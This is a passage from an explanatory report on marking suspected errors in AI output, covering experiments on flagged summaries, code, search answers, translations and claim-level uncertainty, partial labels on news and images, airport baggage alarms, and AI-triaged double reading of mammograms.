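This argument assumes that friction is about as accurate as abstention and less harmful. The paper works through hypothetical cases and has no experiment to support either assumption. With the same threshold, both rules single out the same people, but only friction lets the official see the doubtful prediction about them. If the model wrongly rates an applicant as a bad risk because its training data included few people like them, showing that rating could do more harm than hiding it, as showing wrong guesses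 did with the Serengeti images. Hiding it leaves the applicant exposed to the official's own biases, and the clinicians' missed treatments show that people do not simply revert to their unaided judgement when the model abstains. Which is worse for a particular group depends on how biased the model and the officials are, and the paper accepts that evidence would have to settle whether friction is fairer in practice.

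The proportionality argument can also count against friction, because a lender could instead show the model's confidence on every application, so that no group received a special warning. The paper acknowledges this option but sets it aside because it is not the usual practice, and a court looking for a less discriminatory alternative might not dismiss it for that reason. Another apparent remedy, a separate threshold for each group, could itself count as direct discrimination.

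Automating the confident cases also raises a legal difficulty. According to the paper, UK data-protection law prohibits a machine alone from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to grant a loan, unless legislation authorises it, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. An official who approves every unflagged prediction without reviewing it could turn a nominally human decision into an automated one. The paper therefore recommends that officials in high-risk settings record why they agree or disagree with the model. Applying this to unflagged cases too would bring back some of the blanket friction that a selective tool is meant to avoid.

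## Marking suspected errors in AI-written text, code and translations

A page of AI-written text can contain dozens of claims, most of them right, and a flag on the whole page does little to help readers find the wrong ones. Some tools therefore mark individual passages for checking, which adds friction only to those passages.

### Company summaries at Accenture

MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried this on realistic office work, in a field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). They had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. Each person received text from ChatGPT and the prompts behind it, and could use as much or as little of the text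 as they liked.

One group got text with no marks. For a second group, the researchers marked possibly untrue statements in orange and, below the text, listed in blue anything in the prompt that the output had left out. A third group saw the same marks, plus purple ones on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt, internal databases and public sources.

| | No marks | Suspected errors and omissions marked | Likely-correct text marked too |
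|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | No significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | No significant difference | 61% |

The narrower marking looks like the better design, since people detected about as many omissions with it and did not take significantly longer. However, the study could have missed a moderate slowdown, because each group had about 47 people, if the groups were equal, and the time such work takes varies a lot from person to person. The researchers do not report the average difference in time.

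Omissions are also an easy test, because the tool listed what was missing and people only had to read the list. They still detected only about half. Marks helped less with false statements. The group without marks missed 31% more errors than the groups with marks in the first summary and 10% more in the second, so marking reduced missed errors by about 24% and 9%. The researchers do not report the share of errors each group caught.

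These gains may be larger than a real product would achieve. The marking tool was hypothetical, and the researchers produced its marks partly with software and partly by hand. An automatic tool would probably mark more correct statements and miss more wrong ones.

The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked, which could have shown whether the marking affected how well people checked the unmarked text. But the article does not report separately how many of these errors people caught, and there appears to be no fuller paper that does. People may have caught more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones.

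That figure would be especially useful for judging the purple marks. When a tool marks only suspected errors, plain text could be either confirmed or unchecked. Purple marks show which text the tool has confirmed, so a planted error stands out as something it could not confirm. The slower design may have been worth the extra time if people spent it checking those passages, but not if they spent it rereading purple text.

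People's summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so an unmarked error that nobody noticed had a good chance of reaching the final version.

People in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Renée Gosline of MIT, one of the researchers, sees this as a sign of overconfidence, Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. A simpler explanation is that the marks showed people where the errors were without teaching them how to find errors themselves, in which case the benefit would disappear once the marks were removed.

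### Code: improbable words or likely edits

A tool that makes its own marks needs a score for each passage. The easiest score to get comes from the language model that wrote the text. These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. A tool can mark the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. But a low probability may only mean that many options were good, as when a programmer names a new variable.

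In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this method with marking the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. They had nine programmers repair code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with six working on each task. They then marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the probability cut-off so that both methods marked about the same amount of code.

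Another 30 programmers then completed three short Python tasks, one without marks and one with each kind of mark. They had ten minutes per task and could run a set of tests on their code.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
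| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

People were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no marks, but this difference fell just short of significance, though the time limit probably reduced the measured gain. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

Marking likely edits also led people to change more of those tokens, 65% compared with 47% without marks. Marking improbable tokens made almost no difference (26% with marks and 23% without). Many of these marks fell on correct code, such as the words "if" and "return", while obvious mistakes such as a wrong function name went unmarked. One participant ignored the marks as noise.

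The marks on likely edits do not seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code. People left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, and the reported averages imply almost the same figure for those tokens when the code had no marks. But most of those tokens were correct, so people could easily have missed more of the wrong ones without changing the figure much.

In one task, participants had to write code that converts numbers to base 7, and the only edit marked as likely was a stray zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still had an unmarked error that made it fail in one unusual case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw the zero marked submitted code with this error, compared with three of the ten who saw improbable tokens marked and two of the eleven who saw no marks. The groups were too small to show a difference. However, the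 three who had seen the zero marked submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, against 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those who made the mistake in the other groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people relied too much on the marks.

A tool that learns from people's past edits will not mark errors that people usually overlook. The programmers who supplied the edits had tests too, and had little reason to look further once their code passed. The marks in this experiment also had an advantage that a general tool would lack, since six people had already repaired the same code.

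### Search answers: marking doubtful numbers

A model's word probabilities may be more useful for questions with only one right answer, such as a car's cargo space. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023) asked people to choose between two sport utility vehicles by comparing their ratios of cargo space to length. In a first experiment with 90 people, those using an AI search tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using an ordinary search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on routine pairs. On a pair chosen because the AI often gave the wrong cargo space for one vehicle, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

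In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool. For one group, the tool marked numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw more probable numbers marked in green, and a third saw no marks. On the difficult pair, 26% chose correctly without marks, 53% with red marks only and 58% with both colors. Accuracy on the routine pairs was high in all three groups.

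The marks worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people who put the whole comparison into a single question, 15 of 31 who saw marks asked a useful follow-up about the difficult pair, compared with 2 of 19 who saw none. Asking again took some extra time. The marks also had a small downside on a routine pair, where 5 of 24 people with marks asked a follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without.

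Asking again was more likely to help in this experiment than it might be with a real search tool, which could repeat its mistake. The researchers gave the AI the true measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so a follow-up would usually produce the right answer. They also set up that pair so that the AI's wrong answers would tend to have low probabilities. The experiment shows that people respond to well-placed marks, but it did not test what they do with an unmarked error. A wrong number with a high probability would have appeared in green for one group, which might have made it more convincing.

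Outside developers can use token probabilities as a trigger only if the company that runs the model provides them. Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their first experiment but had to switch to the older GPT-3 in the second because they could not get token probabilities from the newer model.

### Translation: good marks that did not reliably save time

Professional translators who correct machine translations already compare each sentence with the original, so marks may save them less searching than they save someone skimming a search answer. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested marks on social media posts and biomedical abstracts with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. The main experiment involved 24 of them, and the others helped create the marks or judge the results.

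The 24 translators worked under four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- **No marks.**
- **Marks from earlier translators.** Three other professionals had already corrected the same text. A passage got a mark for a minor error if two of them had changed it, and for a major one if all three had.
- **Marks from a trained error detector.** This was XCOMET, a model that learned from errors that people had labelled in other translations.
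- **Marks from the translation model's uncertainty.** The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off, then marked words whose probability varied a lot between runs.

The marks from earlier translators tested how much a better trigger could help, and they resemble the marks on likely edits in the coding experiment. But no kind of mark made translators consistently faster, and a translator's normal speed mattered more than which marks they saw. Across the whole experiment, marks significantly sped up work into Italian but had little effect on work into Dutch, and passages with more marked text took longer to edit.

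The effect of marks on speed also varied with the kind of text. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed on documents with marks to their speed on a later set without them. Of the translators who had seen marks, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Some of this variation may come from differences between the two sets of documents.

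The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and swapped numbers, and all three kinds of marks covered most of them. The effects of human and automatic marks differed only modestly. With three people in each condition and language, the experiment could have missed a useful gain, but its results give little support to the idea that marks will save translators time once they are accurate enough. Code may be different because a mark can point directly to the cause of a failure, and running the tests shows whether the fix worked.

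### Agreement between answers

A common way to estimate uncertainty in factual text is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. A model that has learned the date of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize should keep answering 1903, while one that hasn't will probably give several different years. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual claims.

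They had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, write an answer to each of about 20,000 prompts, followed by 20 more answers with extra randomness. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, split the first answer into separate claims. It then judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The score for a claim is

> uncertainty = contradicting answers ÷ (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

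If 12 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 do not mention it, its uncertainty is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned a false date and gives it in all 20 answers, no answer contradicts the date, so its uncertainty score is zero. More samples do not help, because they come from the same model. The score measures the model's consistency, which is only an indirect sign of accuracy.

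Five people outside the research team judged whether 2,000 claims were true, and had to cite an outside source for each judgement. A tool that marked claims with an uncertainty of at least 0.5 would have marked 291 of them, and 78% of those were wrong. Of the 1,709 claims left unmarked, 8.6% were wrong. These roughly 147 errors made up 39% of all the errors in the sample.

Zhang and colleagues describe these as errors that the model repeated in every answer, but their more detailed figures suggest that this is only partly true. About 56 of the 147 had an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so some answers did contradict them. A lower cut-off would have marked those claims but also produced more false alarms. The other 91 or so scored below 0.2, so even a much stricter tool would probably miss them.

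### A cheaper score and the errors it leaves

Generating 20 extra answers every time would be slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues' tool, SPANUQ, is instead a small add-on trained to predict the agreement score from the model's internal activity while the model writes. It adds less than 3% to the time it takes to produce an answer. It needs access to that internal activity, so people who use a model only through a company's website or developer interface cannot add it themselves.

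The researchers set aside the claims that SPANUQ rates as most uncertain, then used the human judgements to measure how many errors remain. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Share of claims marked | Error rate in unmarked claims | Share of all errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 45% |
| 40% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 14% |

Marks on the most uncertain claims are by far the most valuable. Claims in the most uncertain fifth are wrong about 51% of the time, compared with 18% in the next fifth and 11% in the one after that. If a check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 20%, the designer's rule would mark only the first fifth, leaving nearly half of the errors unmarked. Reducing the unmarked share of errors to 14% means marking most of the text, which comes close to blanket friction.

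Other scores did worse on the same claims. Marking the most uncertain fifth of claims covers about 55% of the errors with SPANUQ, 35% with a score based on token probabilities, and 29% with the model's stated confidence. Marking claims at random would cover 20%. The result for token probabilities fits the poor results for improbable tokens in the coding experiment. Comparing several answers but giving the whole response a single score covers 31%, because right and wrong claims in the same response get the same mark.

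Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity might reveal uncertainty that never appears in its answers, which could help catch repeated errors, but there is little evidence of this so far. SPANUQ covered fewer errors while marking more text than the original agreement score, which covered 61% of the errors by marking 15% of the claims. Because SPANUQ learned to copy that score, it was not directly trained to treat consistent errors as uncertain.

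The researchers warn that people who see a partly marked response may reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest. This assumption is most dangerous for repeated errors, which get the lowest uncertainty scores despite being wrong. The researchers recommend that tools explain that low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy, and avoid designs that suggest unmarked text has been checked. By that standard, the green marks in the search experiment are risky because they were based only on the model's own probabilities. Accenture's purple marks have a better basis because they relied partly on outside sources.

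### Fewer wasted checks, less attention elsewhere

Even with good marks, people still have to work out what is wrong with a passage and how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that helps with both. It marks specific words, sentences or relationships between facts, ranks them by how much they need checking, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check.

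The researchers compared it with a simpler design that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both designs used the same model to score sentences. Eighteen people used each design once, on different AI-written answers about people, events or science. They had to prepare the answer for a teammate and could check only five items.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
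| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

U-Lens significantly reduced time and wasted checks, and improved the final notes. The difference in correct judgements was not significant, so the interface helped people decide where to look but may not have helped them reach the right conclusion. Wasted checks might rise in normal use, because the researchers left out answers that were nearly free of errors. The interface combined finer marks, rankings, explanations and advice, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

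The interviews suggest that unmarked text got less attention. Six participants worried that focusing on the marks broke up their reading or weakened their understanding of the whole answer. One admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. But one participant, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems outside the marks. Mei and colleagues did not measure how many unmarked errors people caught, so it is unclear which reaction had more effect.

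They recommend letting people switch between checking marked items and reviewing the full response. A full review can catch errors that the marking misses. By SPANUQ's figures, if a tool marked the most uncertain fifth of claims, those claims would contain 55% of the errors. People who checked only those claims and caught 80% of the errors in them would catch 44% of all errors. That would be better for someone who normally finds 30% of the errors in a text, but worse for someone who normally finds half.

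## What people do with items that carry no warning: news labels and baggage screening

The experiments on marked text mostly do not show how many errors people miss in unmarked passages. Researchers have looked more directly at how people react to a missing warning on social media and in airport security. In both settings, a system warns people about some bad items and misses others, and people have to decide how to treat items without a warning.

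### False headlines without a label

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began tagging some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked how the tags would affect belief in false stories that fact-checkers had not reached. A missing tag can mean either that nobody has checked a headline or that someone checked it and found it true. People who assume it was checked will believe an untagged false headline more than they would if no headlines had tags. The researchers call this the implied truth effect.

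In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw a "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), the group with tags rated tagged headlines 0.032 lower and untagged headlines 0.011 higher than the group without tags did. Both effects were statistically significant but small compared with the 0.31 gap between ratings of true and false headlines. The researchers suspect that many people overlooked the tag or did not understand it.

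The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. Beforehand, they read that a fact-checking site had checked 75% of the headlines, along with an explanation of what a missing label meant. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

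| Headlines that people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only label used, willingness to share fell by 13.7 points for false headlines that carried the label and rose by 6.4 points for those that did not. At the end, 38% of this group said that unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified, although the instructions had told them that some were unchecked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews research on labels, notes that the implied truth effect persists even when the labelling policy is explained. Small print such as "unmarked text may contain errors" is therefore unlikely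 to be enough in an AI tool.

### When a missing label is good evidence

People had some reason to trust the unlabelled headlines more. In the second experiment, labelling 12 false headlines left 16 true and 4 false ones unlabelled, so 80% of the unlabelled headlines were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. Using a Bayesian model of how a rational person should update a belief on new evidence, Pennycook and colleagues show that the effect can occur without any error of reasoning.

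The calculation is short if fact-checkers never make mistakes. Write p for a reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c for the chance that fact-checkers have checked it. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c, so

> P(true | no warning) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

A reader who thinks a headline is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 56% on seeing no warning if fact-checkers cover a fifth of all headlines, and to 80% if they cover three-quarters. In the model, adding "TRUE" labels removes this effect. Headlines then go unlabelled only if nobody has checked them, so a missing label is equally likely on true and false headlines and should not change the reader's belief.

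The same formula gives the conditions under which partial labelling does harm. Suppose fact-checkers cover a fifth of headlines and the reader knows it. The reader gives false headlines with a warning no chance of being true and unlabelled headlines a 56% chance. The average over all false headlines is then 44%, down from 50% without labels. If coverage is still a fifth but the reader thinks it is 75%, they give unlabelled headlines an 80% chance, and the average rises to 64%. For someone who believes every warning, partial labelling does harm only if they overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered. In an AI tool, the equivalent mistake is to overestimate the share of errors that the trigger finds.

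Real people also discount warnings, as the 16.1% figure shows. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labels covering fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the spread of false news overall. The sharing figures imply almost the same threshold, since a 6.4-point rise for unlabeled false headlines outweighs a 13.7-point fall for labeled ones when labels cover less than 32%. The estimate assumes that the rise stays the same however few headlines carry labels, but the researchers acknowledge that the rise might shrink if people knew that fact-checkers had not checked most headlines.

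Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, so they don't show what happens when few are labelled. False stories are also less likely to carry a label when they first appear than later. In 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, according to a leaked email cited by Pennycook and colleagues.

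The "TRUE" labels solved one problem but created a smaller one, because people who saw them were less willing to share unlabelled headlines, including true ones that nobody had checked, than people who saw no labels at all. Even so, the group with both labels did best overall. Across labelled and unlabelled headlines, its members would have shared about 17% of the false ones and 43% of the true ones, compared with 21% and 44.5% in the group with only "FALSE" labels, and 30% and 41% in the group with none. The main drawback is that someone has to confirm true items as well as find false ones. In an AI tool, the extra marks may also slow readers down, as the purple ones seem to have done at Accenture.

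### Labels on AI-made images

Platforms that label AI-made images face the same difficulty, because they cannot identify all of them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone judged whether the events in the images had happened.

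On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, and the two wordings worked equally well. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for AI images (0.011). Part of the effect was therefore useful, since people believed real photographs more. The experiment was too small to establish whether they also became more likely to believe unlabelled AI images.

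*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with a total of 11,044 participants, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labelling an image also made people less willing to believe and share the post it appeared in, even when the post's claims were true. The equivalent for an AI tool would be people rejecting right answers because they were flagged, which is the harm that the designer's rule subtracts.

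*It Works When It Works* found that seeing labelled images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later AI images without a label. It attributes this to two reactions cancelling out, with labels implying that unlabelled images were authentic but also making people more suspicious of images in general. Separating the two reactions takes more assumptions than measuring their combined effect, so the explanation is less certain than the result. But it would help explain the earlier experiments on AI advice, in which friction on some questions sometimes made people trust the AI less on others. Whether people relax or grow suspicious may depend on whether they take a warning as a sign that the checking works or that the source is unreliable.

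### Acting on alarms and trusting their absence

Researchers who study alarm systems distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting as an alarm directs. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. The distinction goes back to work by Joachim Meyer, and Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens developed it. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and misses mainly weaken reliance. For an AI tool, a false alarm is a flag on a right answer, and a miss is a wrong answer without a flag.

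This loss of compliance is called the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, Huegli (2021) explains that people who meet many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. Compliance depends on the share of alarms that are correct, known as the positive predictive value. In the underlying airport study, 122 security screeners worked with simulated explosives detectors. When a detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see.

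Misses have a different effect, because people can learn from a miss only if they discover it. An operator who learns that an alarm failed to sound during a fire will check more often, which takes time but makes the next miss less dangerous. Someone who accepts a confident error from an AI may never find out, and then has no reason to stop trusting unflagged answers.

Changing the trigger's threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and anyone who checks a wrong answer finds the error. The example compares a strict trigger, which flags few answers, with a loose one, which flags many. The shares of answers that people check are assumptions chosen to reflect the two responses.

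| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 30 | 120 | 300 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Share of flagged answers that people check | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged answers that people check | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Errors missed because people ignored the flag | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Errors missed among unflagged answers | 24 | 9 | 5 |
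| All errors missed | 26 | 17 | 32 |

The loose trigger flags more than twice as many errors as the strict one, yet people miss more errors with it because they no longer take flags seriously. If they kept checking 80% of the flagged answers, they would miss only 14 errors, but they would have to check 240 flagged answers instead of 96. A designer who tests only how many errors the trigger flags would choose the loose setting, which gives the worst result here. The best threshold depends on how people respond both to flags and to their absence, so a designer has to measure both responses.

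### Rare threats in X-ray images

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, and almost never see a real one. Jeremy Wolfe and other visual search researchers have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the extra misses to a shift in response tendency, meaning that people become less willing to report a target.

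A calculation shows why people might respond this way. Suppose an unclear shape is ten times as common in bags with a weapon as in bags without one. A bag with that shape has a 91% chance of holding a weapon if half of all bags hold one, but only a 1% chance if one bag in a thousand does. A screener who goes by the odds will report the shape in the first case and let the bag through in the second, even though the image is the same. The expected value of control theory also predicts that people will search for less time when targets are rare.

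This is a potential problem for selective friction because a good trigger makes errors rare among the answers it doesn't flag. In the middle column of the table above, 5% of all answers are wrong, but only 1.1% of unflagged answers are. If people respond to rare AI errors as they do to rare weapons, they will miss a larger share of the unflagged errors as the trigger improves. The total number they miss can still fall, because there will be fewer unflagged errors.

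### Bags that the detector did not flag

Many airports use automatic detectors that draw a red frame around anything in the image that might be explosive. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that current detectors of the kind it studied find 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. At some airports, screeners decide from the image whether an alarm is correct. Such an alarm resembles a flag on an AI answer, which the user can examine and dismiss.

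Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners on 534 realistic images of bags, using a simulated detector, and analysed the results of 99 screeners. Sixty-four of the bags contained bombs, 32 contained guns and 32 contained knives. The detector flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms. For one group of screeners, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For a second, they were all on bags with a gun or knife, but the alarm's frame marked a different part of the bag. A third group got half of each kind.

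Screeners found most of the bombs the detector missed. They found 90% to 93% of all bombs, depending on the group. Even if they caught every flagged bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 unflagged ones to reach those totals, so they were still looking when no frame appeared.

That is encouraging, but the experiment's conditions favoured vigilance. The screeners knew the detector's error rates, a quarter of the bags held something prohibited, and trained screeners recognise bombs well from their wires and other parts. No group worked without a detector, so the experiment did not test whether the absence of a frame lowered detection.

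The alarms were also correct far more often (48 of the 80) than they would be at an airport. If one bag in a million held a bomb, a detector that caught 75% of bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of other bags would produce about 93,000 false alarms for every true one. A screener would then have much more reason to dismiss a frame.

The clearest harm came from misplaced frames. The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the two groups of screeners that saw such frames than in the group that did not. The detector was looking only for explosives, but a frame on a harmless object seems to have led some screeners to stop searching before they found the knife. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to see. In the second group, only half of the knife bags had a misplaced frame. If all the extra misses were in those bags, the frame lowered detection there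 by about 16 percentage points.

A warning can therefore make people check less carefully within the item that carries it, as well as in items without one. If an AI tool flags a doubtful date in a paragraph, the reader might confirm the date and miss a wrong name two lines later. Radiologists looking for breast cancer are also helped less by marks on the wrong area than by correct marks.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search instead of letting the screener decide. Screeners would still inspect all the images for guns, knives and bombs, but they could no longer dismiss an alarm, which prevents the cry-wolf effect. Every false alarm would then lead to an extra search, and Huegli and colleagues consider this manageable only if the detectors rarely raise false alarms.

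### Planted threats

Real threats are rare, so airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that a message then shows whether the screener detected or missed the planted threat. Another message appears when an alarm did not involve a planted threat, so that staff can look at the bag itself.

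Planted threats make targets less rare. Together with undercover tests, they raise the share of bags with an apparent threat to about 2% to 4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. They also give screeners feedback they almost never get from real work, and they let airports measure the catch rate, which was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate and let them return only after they pass a test.

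The evidence that planting threats helps screeners detect real ones is mostly indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues reason from findings that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare and that feedback improves motivation and mental performance. A direct test would compare similar screeners with and without planted threats, using separate undercover tests to see which group caught more. The reasoning is plausible, but if rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a threat, planting threats should also make them more willing to report harmless objects.

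Planted threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% looked flawed or showed an unrealistic situation. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

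Individual scores also require many trials. If a screener's true catch rate is 88%, a score based on 50 planted threats can easily be 9 points too high or too low. With 500 planted threats, the margin is about 3 points. For this reason, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling data before judging individuals.

### Planted errors and random checks in AI tools

An AI tool could plant errors among its unflagged answers in the same way. Swaroop and colleagues used a few deliberately wrong suggestions to identify people who relied too much on AI. In regular use, the tool would have to reveal and remove each planted error before the work continued, or the planted errors would add to the mistakes the tool was supposed to prevent. Reusing old cases with known errors avoids that danger but gives people extra work.

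The larger drawback is that planted errors work by making people look harder at everything. Suppose 1,000 unflagged answers contain 10 errors, each of which wastes an hour if missed. Adding 21 old cases with known errors raises the error rate that people see from 1% to about 3%. If this lifts their catch rate from 30% to 50%, they catch two more real errors and save 120 minutes. But if they spend a minute on each planted case and six extra seconds on each original answer, the added work takes 121 minutes. Planting errors can bring back much of the extra work of blanket friction, so it makes most sense where missed errors do a lot of harm.

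Planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI makes. In the student-grades experiment, the reversed predictions were probably easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. Obvious planted errors will inflate the measured catch rate, and users may learn to expect errors of that kind and overlook subtler ones. If people think the AI made the planted errors, they may also reject more of its correct answers.

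The other remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases. Random checks can find real errors, including confident ones that no designer thought to plant, and can be used to estimate how often unflagged cases are wrong. But most of these checks find nothing. If 1% of unflagged answers are wrong, it takes an average of 100 careful checks to find one error.

Either users or a separate auditor can check unflagged answers. A tool could send its users some unflagged answers at random, with the same friction as flagged ones. This keeps users in practice but makes flags less informative. With the middle trigger in the invented example, adding a random 5% of the unflagged answers would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 33% to 25%, and users might comply less as a result. Telling users which checks are random avoids this, but they may then treat those checks as a formality. A separate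 auditor keeps flags as informative as before, but costs more and doesn't keep users alert.

A tool that used both remedies could estimate how many errors get through, because audits measure how common errors are and planted errors measure how often users catch them. Suppose an auditor checks 500 of 10,000 unflagged answers before users see them and finds 5 errors, a rate of 1%, and users catch 60% of the planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 40 of the roughly 100 errors in the whole set will get through. The estimate is rough even if the planted errors are realistic, because finding 5 errors in 500 answers is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%, which would mean that between about 12 and 92 errors get through.

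## Breast screening: a second reader only for higher-risk scans

Like airport screeners, radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays) look through thousands of images for something rare and hard to see. In most European programmes two radiologists read every scan, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. The programme then either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests.

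Double reading is older than AI, but it works like blanket friction, because no woman gets a result until a second person has read her scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. If an AI scores each scan for risk, a programme can use the score as a trigger and keep the second reader for higher-risk scans. The second reading is meant to prevent missed cancers, but a scan with a low score won't get one even if cancer is present.

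### The Swedish trial

Lång and colleagues tested this in MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. After each scan, software assigned it at random to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The 16 radiologists knew which group a scan was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

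In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to turn the marks on only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

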